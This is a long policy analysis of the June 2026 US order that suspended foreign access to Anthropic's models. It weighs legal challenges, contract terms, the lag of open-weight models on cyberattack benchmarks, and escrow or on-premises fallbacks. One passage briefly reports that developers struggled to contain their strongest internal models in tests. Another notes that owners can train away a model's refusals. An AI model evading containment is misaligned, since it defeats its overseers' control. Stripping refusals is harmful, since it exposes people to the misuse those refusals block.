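The government could reply that a customer can extract a good part of a model through distillation without ever seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to ordinary software, most of which reaches users as object code that computers can run but people can hardly read. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a patient engineer could work out the source code from it. This comparison looks weaker now than it did in June, because reverse engineering is slow, while the distillation Anthropic reported in September took place on a huge scale within months.

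Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, which seems to be the government's best. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items, so a working exploit that Fable writes for a foreign user might be controlled technology. But a bug fix for hospital software is not, so to justify barring all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate the exploit from the bug fix. The legal question would then depend, like the safety question, on how serious Amazon's finding was, which is disputed.

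No court settled this question while the controls were in force. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. The controls ended seven days later, and judges are often reluctant to rule on a restriction that no longer applies. Even a clear win for Legion might not last, because Congress could pass the Remote Access Security Act to give the department the power it may have lacked.

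Anthropic had reason to expect little short-term help from a good legal case. It had sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and a federal judge had ruled that the directive could not be enforced because it seemed designed to punish the company, according to Mishcon de Reya. That ruling did not stop another department from acting in June. This time Anthropic complied and negotiated. Defying the letter would have exposed the company to criminal penalties in order to protect a few weeks' sales. Fortune (2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

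### Why a supply contract gave no remedy

A customer's contract would have been little help on 13 June, because Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend access when the law requires it. A better contract would not have restored the model either, because no court would order a company to commit a crime.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by two American lawyers, identifies a more ordinary gap in contracts for online services. These contracts usually offer a small credit for a short outage and may let the customer leave after a very long one, but an 18-day suspension falls between the two. The lawyers recommend clauses that lower fees during a suspension, provide help in moving to another model, and allow the customer to terminate if the suspension lasts too long. They also want the supplier to disclose any pending or threatened export order and commit to telling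 customers about any new one, since the Commerce Department gave customers no notice and did not ask for their views.

These clauses are worth having, but they mostly refund what the customer paid. If a ministry paid €1 million a month for Fable, a full refund for 18 days would be about €600,000. The hypothetical benefits ministry from earlier sections would lose €50 million in a cut-off.

The ministry could ask for the whole €50 million as a penalty. But a government order affects all customers on the same day. If a thousand customers held such a clause, the provider would owe €50 billion at once for an order it did not choose and could not prevent. An insurer would have the same difficulty, because it can cover a thousand separate losses much more easily than a thousand simultaneous ones. A provider might give these terms to a few important customers, but hardly to enough customers to make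 access secure in general.

A provider can still promise to do what the law allows. It could commit to telling the customer about an order the same evening, keeping its older models running, applying for a licence in the customer's name, and challenging an order it considers unlawful. Anthropic did the first two in June without having promised to. A commitment to apply for licences might be the most useful of these to an allied ministry, because Lutnick's letter required permission for foreign use rather than banning it outright. A provider that had prepared the paperwork for its most sensitive customers could at least have applied on the first morning.

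### What Washington kept

Lutnick lifted the controls conditionally. Anthropic had committed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The detailed terms are secret. In the last paragraph of his 30 June letter, which Spencer Fane quotes, Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave neither Anthropic nor its customers a right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

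Very few people need to agree before the department uses this power. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and that the law did not require them to. An ally with long-standing good relations at the State Department or the Pentagon might therefore have had nobody to argue its case before the order was issued.

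The government also gained influence over models before their release. An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before selling it. The order states that it does not create any mandatory licensing or approval requirement.

After June, companies had less reason to treat the process as voluntary. By Sacks's account, Anthropic turned down a request and then received an order. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners whose names the company had shared with officials. OpenAI agreed, calling this a "short-term step". According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Washington was starting to control the release of frontier models.

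By autumn, developers were also restricting customers on their own initiative. In September, OpenAI said it would sell its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, because the model had reached what OpenAI calls a "critical" level of risk (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). It makes little difference to a foreign defender whether a company or a government chooses the trusted testers, except that possibly only one of them will listen to its complaints.

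It is unclear which organisations outside the United States now have access to the strongest Mythos models. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including the international ones. The next day it announced that access to Mythos 5 was back, but named no foreign partner. In September it released updated versions of Fable and Mythos. The White House's request that month about Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that even close allies now wait their turn.

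A June presidential memorandum on AI and national security directs US agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that a week later the government made Anthropic do this to allied governments. The memorandum suggests that even a customer as well informed as the US government does not think a supplier's goodwill is enough. The United States can back its demand with law because its suppliers are American, but no ally has that power over Anthropic.

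### Models that never go on sale

A guarantee normally covers models that a provider sells. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used a stronger system, "Model 2", for coding and generating data, and that it had no plans to release it (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Anthropic described this as normal research practice. Model 2's improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so customers were probably not missing much at that point.

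They may be missing more now. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at the two companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to a summary in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026), the sources described systems far more capable than anything on sale, some of which the companies had struggled to contain even in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training stronger models. Neither company had announced a decision. The sources were close to this debate, and some presumably spoke to a reporter to influence it, but their number gives the report some weight.

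If the companies kept their best models to themselves, a provider could fully honour a guarantee while its customers fell further behind it. A customer might ask for whatever model the provider sells to anyone else, which would protect it from being singled out but would not cover models the provider sells to nobody. If the companies instead chose to sell narrower products, a state could do better by naming a function in its contract. For example, a cyber defence agency could ask for the provider's best available search for flaws in the software it submits. The provider could then run a model it would never release and hand over only a list of vulnerabilities.

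People who want to own weights gain nothing directly from this weakness in guarantees, since a company that considers a model too dangerous to rent out will not publish it. But holding a model back reduces the lead that renters have over owners. Suppose open-weight models match a closed model nine months after its developer finishes it. The developer's customers would be nine months ahead of people who run open weights if it sold access at once, but only four months ahead if it waited five months, so a state would give up less by owning. The lead would shrink by less than five months if open-weight developers depend on distilling the closed models, because they would have to wait for the release too.

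### A precedent or a mistake

Spencer Fane's lawyers expect export controls to remain an emergency tool, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce". Past "is informed" letters give this view some support. In the chip trade, according to Just Security, letters to single companies often preceded broader public restrictions.

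By the end of June, after the order, Anthropic had offered the government early access to new models, a significant amount of computing power for research, and staff to work on the government's priorities. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic may well have wanted to offer the rest anyway. Still, an official could reasonably conclude that the order had helped secure these offers.

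The government may, however, simply have made a mistake and corrected it. The reported flaw gave attackers little that weaker models did not already offer, security executives protested, and the controls lasted 18 days. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government too wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A quick return was not assured, since prediction markets in mid-June put the odds of one by 1 July at roughly 58 to 67%, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). As far as is publicly known, Washington has not ordered another released model offline since.

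The government may instead have been mainly hostile to Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. If hostility was the main reason, a foreign ministry could protect itself fairly well by renting from a developer on better terms with the White House, for as long as those terms lasted. The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts against this explanation, though a request to delay a launch is much milder than an order to shut down a model in use.

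The June shutdown was reversed in 18 days, but that may be a poor guide for foreign customers planning for the next one. The June order hurt Americans because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, and American users and security experts were among those who complained. Tech Jacks Solutions retracted an early report that Fable had come back on 18 June with nationality checks. No such system existed then, but Anthropic has since expanded its identity checks. A provider that could tell its users apart could obey the same order by cutting off only foreigners. Americans would keep the model, the provider would keep most of its domestic revenue, and much of the pressure that helped to end the June shutdown would disappear.

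Waiting for more evidence will help less than it might seem, because a year without a new shutdown order reveals little. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Washington now has a habit of issuing these orders, with a 30% chance of a new one each year, or that June was close to a one-off, with a 3% chance. A new order within the year would raise the probability of a habit from 50% to 91%. A year without one would lower it only to 42%, and three such years to 27%. Quiet years are even weaker evidence if developers now show their models to officials first and leave out the customers that officials dislike, since Washington can then get its way without issuing orders.

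Washington's handling of particular cases would be more informative than a count of orders. Anthropic expects people to keep finding ways around its safeguards, so the government will have to choose again between asking for a patch and pulling a model. Foreign customers could be more confident of keeping access if the next serious flaw turned up in a model from OpenAI or Google and the government asked for a patch, warned its allies and published its reasons. A court ruling that answering a prompt is not an export would also help, provided Congress didn't override it. Customers abroad would have more reason to worry if the government again acted within an afternoon and this time let Americans keep the model.

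## What is lost when access ends, and what owned weights replace

Foreign customers cannot rule out another order like the one of June 2026, so they need some idea of how it would affect them. A customer who loses a model has to move to another and accept any difference in quality. Neither seems to have been a major problem for most customers in July 2024 or June 2026, because they had other models to move to.

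### Chinese developers after July 2024

Chinese companies began competing for OpenAI's customers before the block took effect. Lu reports that Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and several start-ups, including Moonshot and Zhipu, offered free "moving packages" to help developers switch. Zhipu offered 150 million free tokens, and Baidu made its flagship model free for the first time. DingTalk, a workplace messaging service, had connected seven Chinese models to its platform by 26 June.

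One Chinese technology outlet estimated that domestic models could replace OpenAI's in 80% of common uses, though Lu could not tell how it had calculated this. Developers seemed less convinced, since they had been putting up with virtual private networks, resellers and unstable connections to keep using OpenAI's models. Lu takes this as good evidence that the domestic models were noticeably worse.

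The timing of the block makes it a weak explanation for the later success of Chinese models. Chinese state media were already celebrating Alibaba's Qwen-2 as the world's best open model on 27 June, twelve days before OpenAI began enforcing the block. Companies could also get around it by renting OpenAI's models from Microsoft, and smaller developers could use services that reroute requests, which generally cost less than a private network. To the extent that the block did work, it deprived some Chinese laboratories of OpenAI's answers, which they had used to train their own models.

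The block probably sent some paying customers to domestic providers. Lu compares it to Google's departure from China in 2010. Baidu's share of the search market rose from under 60% in early 2009 to over 70% in mid-2010. But Lu had heard from few customers and gives no figures on how many developers switched models. Without such figures, nobody can separate the block's effect from the effects of the American chip controls, which began in October 2022, and the money Chinese companies were investing anyway. The block may have sped up a shift that had already begun, but it probably explains little of China's progress since.

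### Customers in June 2026

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, some businesses had built Fable 5 or Mythos 5 into their production systems, and their work stopped partway through when Anthropic switched the models off. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available.

In a commentary for AI Frontiers published a week after the order, Shamir judged that Europe was not much worse off for the time being. OpenAI was still selling GPT-5.5, which Shamir considered comparable to Fable, and open-weight models were only months behind. European governments had not yet built American models deeply into public administration or critical infrastructure. Shamir expected the loss to grow only if the restrictions lasted and the gap between American models and the alternatives widened. The main exception was cyber defence, where the EU had obtained Mythos about two months after the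 first American organisations and had no close substitute when it lost access.

The hypothetical benefits ministry from earlier sections gained €10 million a year by renting the best model instead of running the best one it could own. If it could have switched immediately to a working fallback, losing the rented model for 18 days would have cost it about €0.5 million. It would lose the €50 million in that example only if it went without the better model for five years or had no fallback ready.

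The next cut-off could do more damage. Jonas Geiping, a researcher at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, warned that losing access during a diplomatic conflict could seriously damage the European economy if business processes no longer function without strong AI (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Geiping was worried about how dependent Europe might become, so his warning is compatible with Shamir's view that it depended little on these models in June.

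There is little good data on whether customers changed suppliers after the shutdown. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that Siemens, Renault, Orange and ChapsVision use models from Europe, the United States and China. Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European ones. These companies are less exposed to any one government, but the article does not show that they added suppliers because of the June order. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, told Raconteur that most European businesses still put adoption, productivity and performance ahead of sovereignty.

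Open models have gained users. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, Fireworks, an American company that hosts them, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Price could explain this at least as well as fear of losing access to closed models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model trailed the leading closed model by three points on a general index and cost 60% as much.

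Fireworks' customers rent open models much as others rent Claude, and hold no weights themselves. They still get some of the protection of owning weights, because if Fireworks cut them off, they could rent the same model from another host. That might be enough for a small company that can't afford its own machines.

### How far open models trail

The value of owned weights as a fallback depends mainly on how good the best downloadable model is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, using a general index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Fable 5.2,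 had 368 points.

The lag depends on when it is measured. It was only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and it has grown by a day every day since. Small differences in score may also change the lag by months, because closed models improve in jumps and an open model may either just beat a closed model's score or fall just short of it.

If the June cut-off had been permanent, a customer could still have owned a model of at least Fable 5's general ability within five months. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5 on this index, and its weights came out 145 days after the order. Until then, the customer could have used GPT-5.5 or one of Anthropic's older models.

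Other estimates of the lag are somewhat higher. In September, Mozilla estimated it at about 4.4 months, using data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. By Mozilla's figures, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the best closed model can complete a 12-hour task, the best open one can complete a task of about 7 hours.

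It is less clear that the gap is closing. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the gap on Artificial Analysis' headline index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this result and repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, where the average gap had stayed almost flat at just under five months. When 3 December came, Raschka measured a gap of three months on a different index from the same firm. This fits Dborin's doubts better than the projection.

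Cloutier and colleagues also warn against using a single set of benchmarks to measure the gap between open and closed models over several years. Once both score near the top of an old test, the gap on that test disappears, even if closed models are still well ahead on harder work.

None of these estimates counts models that developers keep private, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with such models. If companies withhold more of their strongest models, as the previous section discussed, open models will fall further behind what the companies themselves use. That would not make a customer's fallback any worse, because the customer cannot lose access to a model it could never use.

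### Kimi K3 on a simulated network

The gap is wider for cyberattacks than for general ability, which matters to defenders because they need to find the same flaws as attackers. The most detailed example is a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, published on 23 July 2026 (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). In one of the two tests, evaluators asked the model to attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines on four subnets, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete all 32 steps of the attack. NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

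The other test was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The table combines figures from Woodward and Rogoyski and from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
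| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest |
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

The comparison probably exaggerates what an ordinary customer loses by switching to Kimi K3. The evaluators turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their maximum ability, but customers use these models with the safeguards on and would have run into refusals. Both kinds of model also had an easy target. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the evaluators gave Kimi K3 a foothold in the network. The network had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

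The results also became outdated quickly. In August, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it was strong at building complete attacks on its own, like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. They work with Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in warning about open competitors, and they may have made GLM-5.3 look slightly closer to the frontier than it was. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it and Mythos Preview scored 165, though some of the index's scores rest on only a few tests.

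GLM-5.3 was also not very reliable at long attacks. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but leading closed models did better.

### Why the gap depends on the task

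Small differences in reliability on each step become large differences in success on long tasks. If an attack has 32 equally difficult steps and a single failure ends the attempt, a model that succeeds at 93% of steps completes the attack about 10% of the time (0.93³² ≈ 0.10). A model that succeeds at 98.7% of steps completes it about 66% of the time, though a test of single steps would show the two less than six percentage points apart. Real steps differ in difficulty and models can often retry, but the 10% and 66% completion rates are close to those of Kimi K3 and the strongest closed models on the simulated network.

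AISI's own measurements show the same pattern. On 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 performed most like a closed model released 4.3 months before it. On the simulated network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it, as Import AI (2026) reports. AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Distillation may be another reason for the difference, as The Decoder suggests. A laboratory that trains on a closed model's answers can copy only the abilities that appear in those answers. Closed models answer plenty of ordinary programming questions but often refuse to write attacks. In September, Anthropic described Zhipu's trouble distilling Fable 5's cyber abilities, which fits this explanation.

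Developers can also deliberately weaken a model before publishing it. Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). So the open model closest to the frontier overall may be a poor choice for a cyber defender. An owner can fairly easily train a model to stop refusing requests, but teaching it an ability it lacks is usually harder.

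Owners can sometimes close part of the gap by training the model further. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, did this with Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 to improve it for professional work. In the company's own tests, the new model averaged 78.4% on legal tasks, up from 73.3% for the original and level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 78.3%. On coding it scored 39.9%, lower than the original's 43.9% and far below Opus 4.8's 57.4%. The company could have chosen tests that favor its own model, but it probably didn't, since it also published the poor coding results.

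The benefits ministry might find this encouraging, because its work is more like legal analysis than coding. But it would need a large budget. The final training run cost under $450,000, but Chen and colleagues estimate that the whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and reusable research. They never had more than 368 graphics processors. Only adapting a model to the national language could cost much less, a few million dollars per model by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate.

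### What a copy needs in order to run

Kimi K3 is harder to run than to download. At one byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes, more memory than any single accelerator (the kind of chip that runs AI models) has. Moonshot recommends at least 64. At an illustrative €40,000 each, 64 chips would cost about €2.6 million before servers, electricity and staff. One such cluster can handle a limited number of requests at a time, so a government with several large agencies would need many clusters. This helps explain the large sums Woodward and Rogoyski estimate for a national facility. They also propose spending tens of millions a year on people who can test, adapt and operate the models.

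Almost every country has to import these chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. A state under an embargo could not replace broken chips or add new ones. It would fall behind fairly quickly, since the computing capacity added worldwide is doubling every nine months.

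National AI projects have not removed this dependence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracked such projects for its Sovereign AI Index, published in April 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, about 70% of them involve at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of these partners are American. The index concludes that building national data centres to escape American clouds mostly replaces one dependence on American technology with another. This still helps a state worried about a sudden cut-off, because an embargo on chips takes effect much more slowly than a loss of cloud access.

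Owners may also face legal limits. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a custom licence, TechInformed reports. A licence cannot disable a downloaded copy, but a ministry has to obey the law, so it should read the terms before building on the model.

### How a copy ages

An owned model keeps the abilities it had when it was downloaded, while closed models continue to improve. If a state downloads a model that is 4.4 months behind closed models, and developers then stop publishing weights, its copy will be 16.4 months behind a year later. If closed models keep improving at the pace Mozilla measured, they will by then handle tasks about eight times as long as the state's copy can, up from 1.74 times when it was downloaded.

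This hardly matters for a task that stays the same, such as reading benefits claims. The ministry also avoids the forced retirements described earlier, because it decides when to replace the model and retest its system.

Cyber defence is different because the attackers get better models too. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre showing that, in a simulated attack on a company, the best public model in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months earlier. A defender that checked its network with an 18-month-old model would have missed much of what an attacker with a current one could do.

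Some of those attackers use open weights, so no cut-off affects them. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the flaws from patches that had not yet reached users. A defender can also run GLM-5.3 but still has to install the patches in time, and no model can do that for a badly run organisation.

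A state can avoid most of this ageing by downloading each new open model, as long as developers keep publishing them. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen told The Decoder that nobody should count on commercial companies to do so. Developers have become a little more cautious. Besides Moonshot's curbs on K3.1 Pro, Zhipu first gave GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Both companies later published the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing could restrict future releases, for example if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests.

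The supply no longer depends only on China, though. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and Raschka ranks it first among American open models. It scores at about the level Fable 5 reached in June. A complete halt would therefore require several companies in two rival countries to stop publishing, which seems unlikely in the next year or so unless both governments decide open release is too dangerous.

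### Political limits on open weights

Governments can also make it harder to use weights that are already public. In July 2026, reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open models led to heavy lobbying. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a letter that the Little Tech Association wrote on behalf of 179 founders and companies. The association accepted stricter rules for government use of models that a foreign adversary controls or operates remotely, but argued that these rules should not normally apply to public weights that an American company runs on its own machines. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' models. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington that week. Both sides gave security reasons, but they also had commercial ones.

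Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. But in November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, that had adopted Chinese open models. The chairs called the trend a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record.

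These are only recommendations, and an American rule would not directly bind a French ministry that runs Kimi in its own data centre. But it could affect the ministry's suppliers. A French software company that also works for the US government might have to remove Chinese models from its products, and an American cloud firm might stop hosting them. The US government could also make access to closed American models conditional on avoiding Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that a dependent state's rented model and its fallback could then both be subject to the same government.

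By Raschka's figures, the best open model was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and the best American open model was 177 days behind. A state that gave up Chinese weights would add about three months to its lag. The benefits ministry could accept that without much trouble, and some governments may prefer to avoid Chinese models because they distrust them.

### Which needs owned weights meet

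Owned weights suit work that a current open model already does well and that changes slowly. The benefits system probably qualifies, and much legal and tax work may too. A state should test this on its own tasks before relying on it, because general scores can mislead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research reports and building data tools. The open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. The best closed models did well on coding and data analysis but also fell short of Epoch's standards overall.

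Owned weights can also replace a rented model for some cyber defence work. Woodward and Rogoyski list sorting through logs, writing rules to detect intruders, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code as jobs that do not need a frontier model. A defender that loses its rented model can keep doing these jobs with a model it owns, provided it has already set up the machines and trained its staff.

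The rest of cyber defence needs a model at least as good as the attacker's, and a copy six months behind may not be. If a closed model can find a flaw that no open model can, an agency needs the closed model to find and repair that flaw before someone else exploits it. Owned weights would let the agency continue its other work after a cut-off, but it would have to wait for open models to catch up before it could find those flaws.

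## Can escrow, local deployment or law take away the power to cut access?

A cyber defence agency that loses access to its closed model has to wait for open models to catch up, unless someone has arranged beforehand for the closed model to keep running. The developer could deposit a copy of the weights with a third party, install the model in the agency's building, or promise in a contract to resist orders to cut access. The developer's government could also pass a law limiting its power to give such orders.

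### Depositing the weights with a third party

Software buyers have long used escrow to protect themselves against a supplier's collapse. The supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who hands it to the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. For a closed model, the deposit would be the weights and the software needed to run them. The provider would normally keep control, but the customer would get its own copy if it lost access.

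No frontier developer seems to have made such a deposit. The closest example is a copy of Microsoft's code in Switzerland, which Chavez says European partners could use if Microsoft had to stop its service. The code might help them run a cloud, but they could not run an AI model on it without the model's weights.

An escrow contract would have to define the event that releases the weights, and somebody would have to certify that it had happened. Bankruptcy is easy to certify because a court records it. A cut-off is easier to dispute, since the provider might make the service extremely slow without ending it, or say that the customer had broken the rules. If release required the provider's agreement, the provider could refuse, and an arbitrator might take months to decide.

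A timer would be quicker, but its length matters. The controls in June 2026 lasted 18 days, so customers would have received nothing if the agent had to release the weights after 30 days without service. With a seven-day timer, they would have received the weights 11 days before Washington lifted the controls. A temporary cut-off would then have permanently given customers a model that the government considered dangerous and whose safeguards they could remove by further training.

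An export order could also make the release illegal. An American agent would have to obey an order like the one in June. A foreign agent would have more freedom, but American export rules can also cover transfers of American technology between two foreign countries, and Washington can put pressure on companies it cannot command. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to cut the Swiss bank MBaer off from the American financial system. Chavez reports that the next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure, and MBaer was already in trouble with its own regulator, so the proposal may not have caused the closure. But a Swiss escrow agent would also need a bank, and might refuse to release the model to a French ministry if doing so put its business at risk.

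The customer could instead hold an encrypted copy of the weights from the start, while trustees in several countries hold shares of the key. Suppose there are five trustees and any three shares unlock the weights. If each trustee has a 20% chance of being unable or unwilling to help in a crisis, the customer gets the key about 94% of the time. If each has a 10% chance of losing its share to a thief, the thief collects three shares less than 1% of the time. Requiring only two shares would raise the customer's chance to 99%, but it would also raise the thief's to 8%. These figures assume the trustees act independently, but a threat of sanctions could stop all five at once.

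Special chips might one day do part of the trustees' job. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that would not run a newly trained model until its developer had shared it with certain other parties. Enforcing such a rule without a trusted third party is technically difficult, so the chips would still need something like an escrow agent. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that the underlying technology may take several years to develop.

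If each country already had a working copy of the model, nobody would need to certify that access had been cut off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies train a frontier model together. One option is to transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would serve local users. A licensed agency in Paris, for example, would already have machines and trained staff when a crisis began, and would answer to French law. But the partners would first have to agree to share the model, and the United States could still block access to the next one. Each extra copy would also give spies another place to steal the weights from.

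### A closed model in the customer's own building

Google already lets customers run closed models on their own premises. In 2025 TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first proprietary frontier model available this way, and said Anthropic and OpenAI did not support on-premises deployment for their latest models. Early users included three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*.

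*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions of the service. The air-gapped version runs on hardware supplied by Google and has no outside connection. The connected version runs on the customer's hardware, but Google manages the software.

The connected version hides the weights even from the owner of the machine. Gemini runs inside a confidential virtual machine, a sealed part of the computer whose memory the processor keeps encrypted. In a process called remote attestation, the processor signs a report of the software it has loaded, and a remote service checks the report for tampering. In a typical design, the provider releases the key to decrypt the weights only if the report passes this check.

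The checks continue while the model is running. According to Google Cloud, the connected version shuts down if it loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes, and stays off until contact returns. If the June order had covered a model on such machines abroad, the provider could have stopped it within about half an hour by cutting contact. The checks also require a subscription to an Intel service, so the customer depends on a second American company.

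Some version of this problem arises whenever a provider hides the weights from the customer. The customer can't read them because it doesn't control the key, so somebody else decides when the machine may use it. A provider could give up that power by leaving a working key in the machine permanently, but then it couldn't withdraw a dangerous model, and a thief would have unlimited time to break into the hardware. A provider worried about theft therefore has good reason to keep some control, even if it never means to use it against an honest customer.

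Nobody can switch off an air-gapped machine over a network. In April 2026 the American cloud company Cirrascale announced a version of Gemini that fits on one server with eight Nvidia chips and can run fully disconnected. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, says in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the server holds the model only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the server, it disables itself and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To get a new model, the customer must either connect the server briefly to Google or have Cirrascale replace it.

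This protects the weights well, but if reloading the model takes a connection, a key or a technician from Google, a state under an embargo would lose its model at the next power failure. Before buying such a server, a ministry should ask the supplier to show that the server can restart after a power cut without outside help.

The provider also keeps considerable rights under the contract. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, customers can use Gemini only on systems that Google operates, and may not download any part of the model. Google may suspend customers immediately if it suspects them of using the service to build a competing product. Customers may not use Google's generative AI for clinical purposes, so a hospital could not rely on it to help diagnose patients, even on a machine on its own premises. When the contract ends, customers must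 stop using the models and delete them.

But these rights are harder to enforce inside a foreign government building. With an API, the provider can cut off a customer by ignoring its requests, but someone may have to visit an air-gapped machine to turn it off. A government facing an attack could refuse to let that person in. This would break its contract, and any staff bound by American law would have to stop working on the machine, but the model might keep running for a while. The French AI and Digital Council doubts that data centres on French soil can prevent a cut-off, but accepts that they may give France some leverage in negotiations with Washington.

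*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports doubts about how isolated supposedly disconnected machines are in practice. Many European defence agencies may remain exposed to a cut-off because their systems are so closely integrated with those of American cloud companies.

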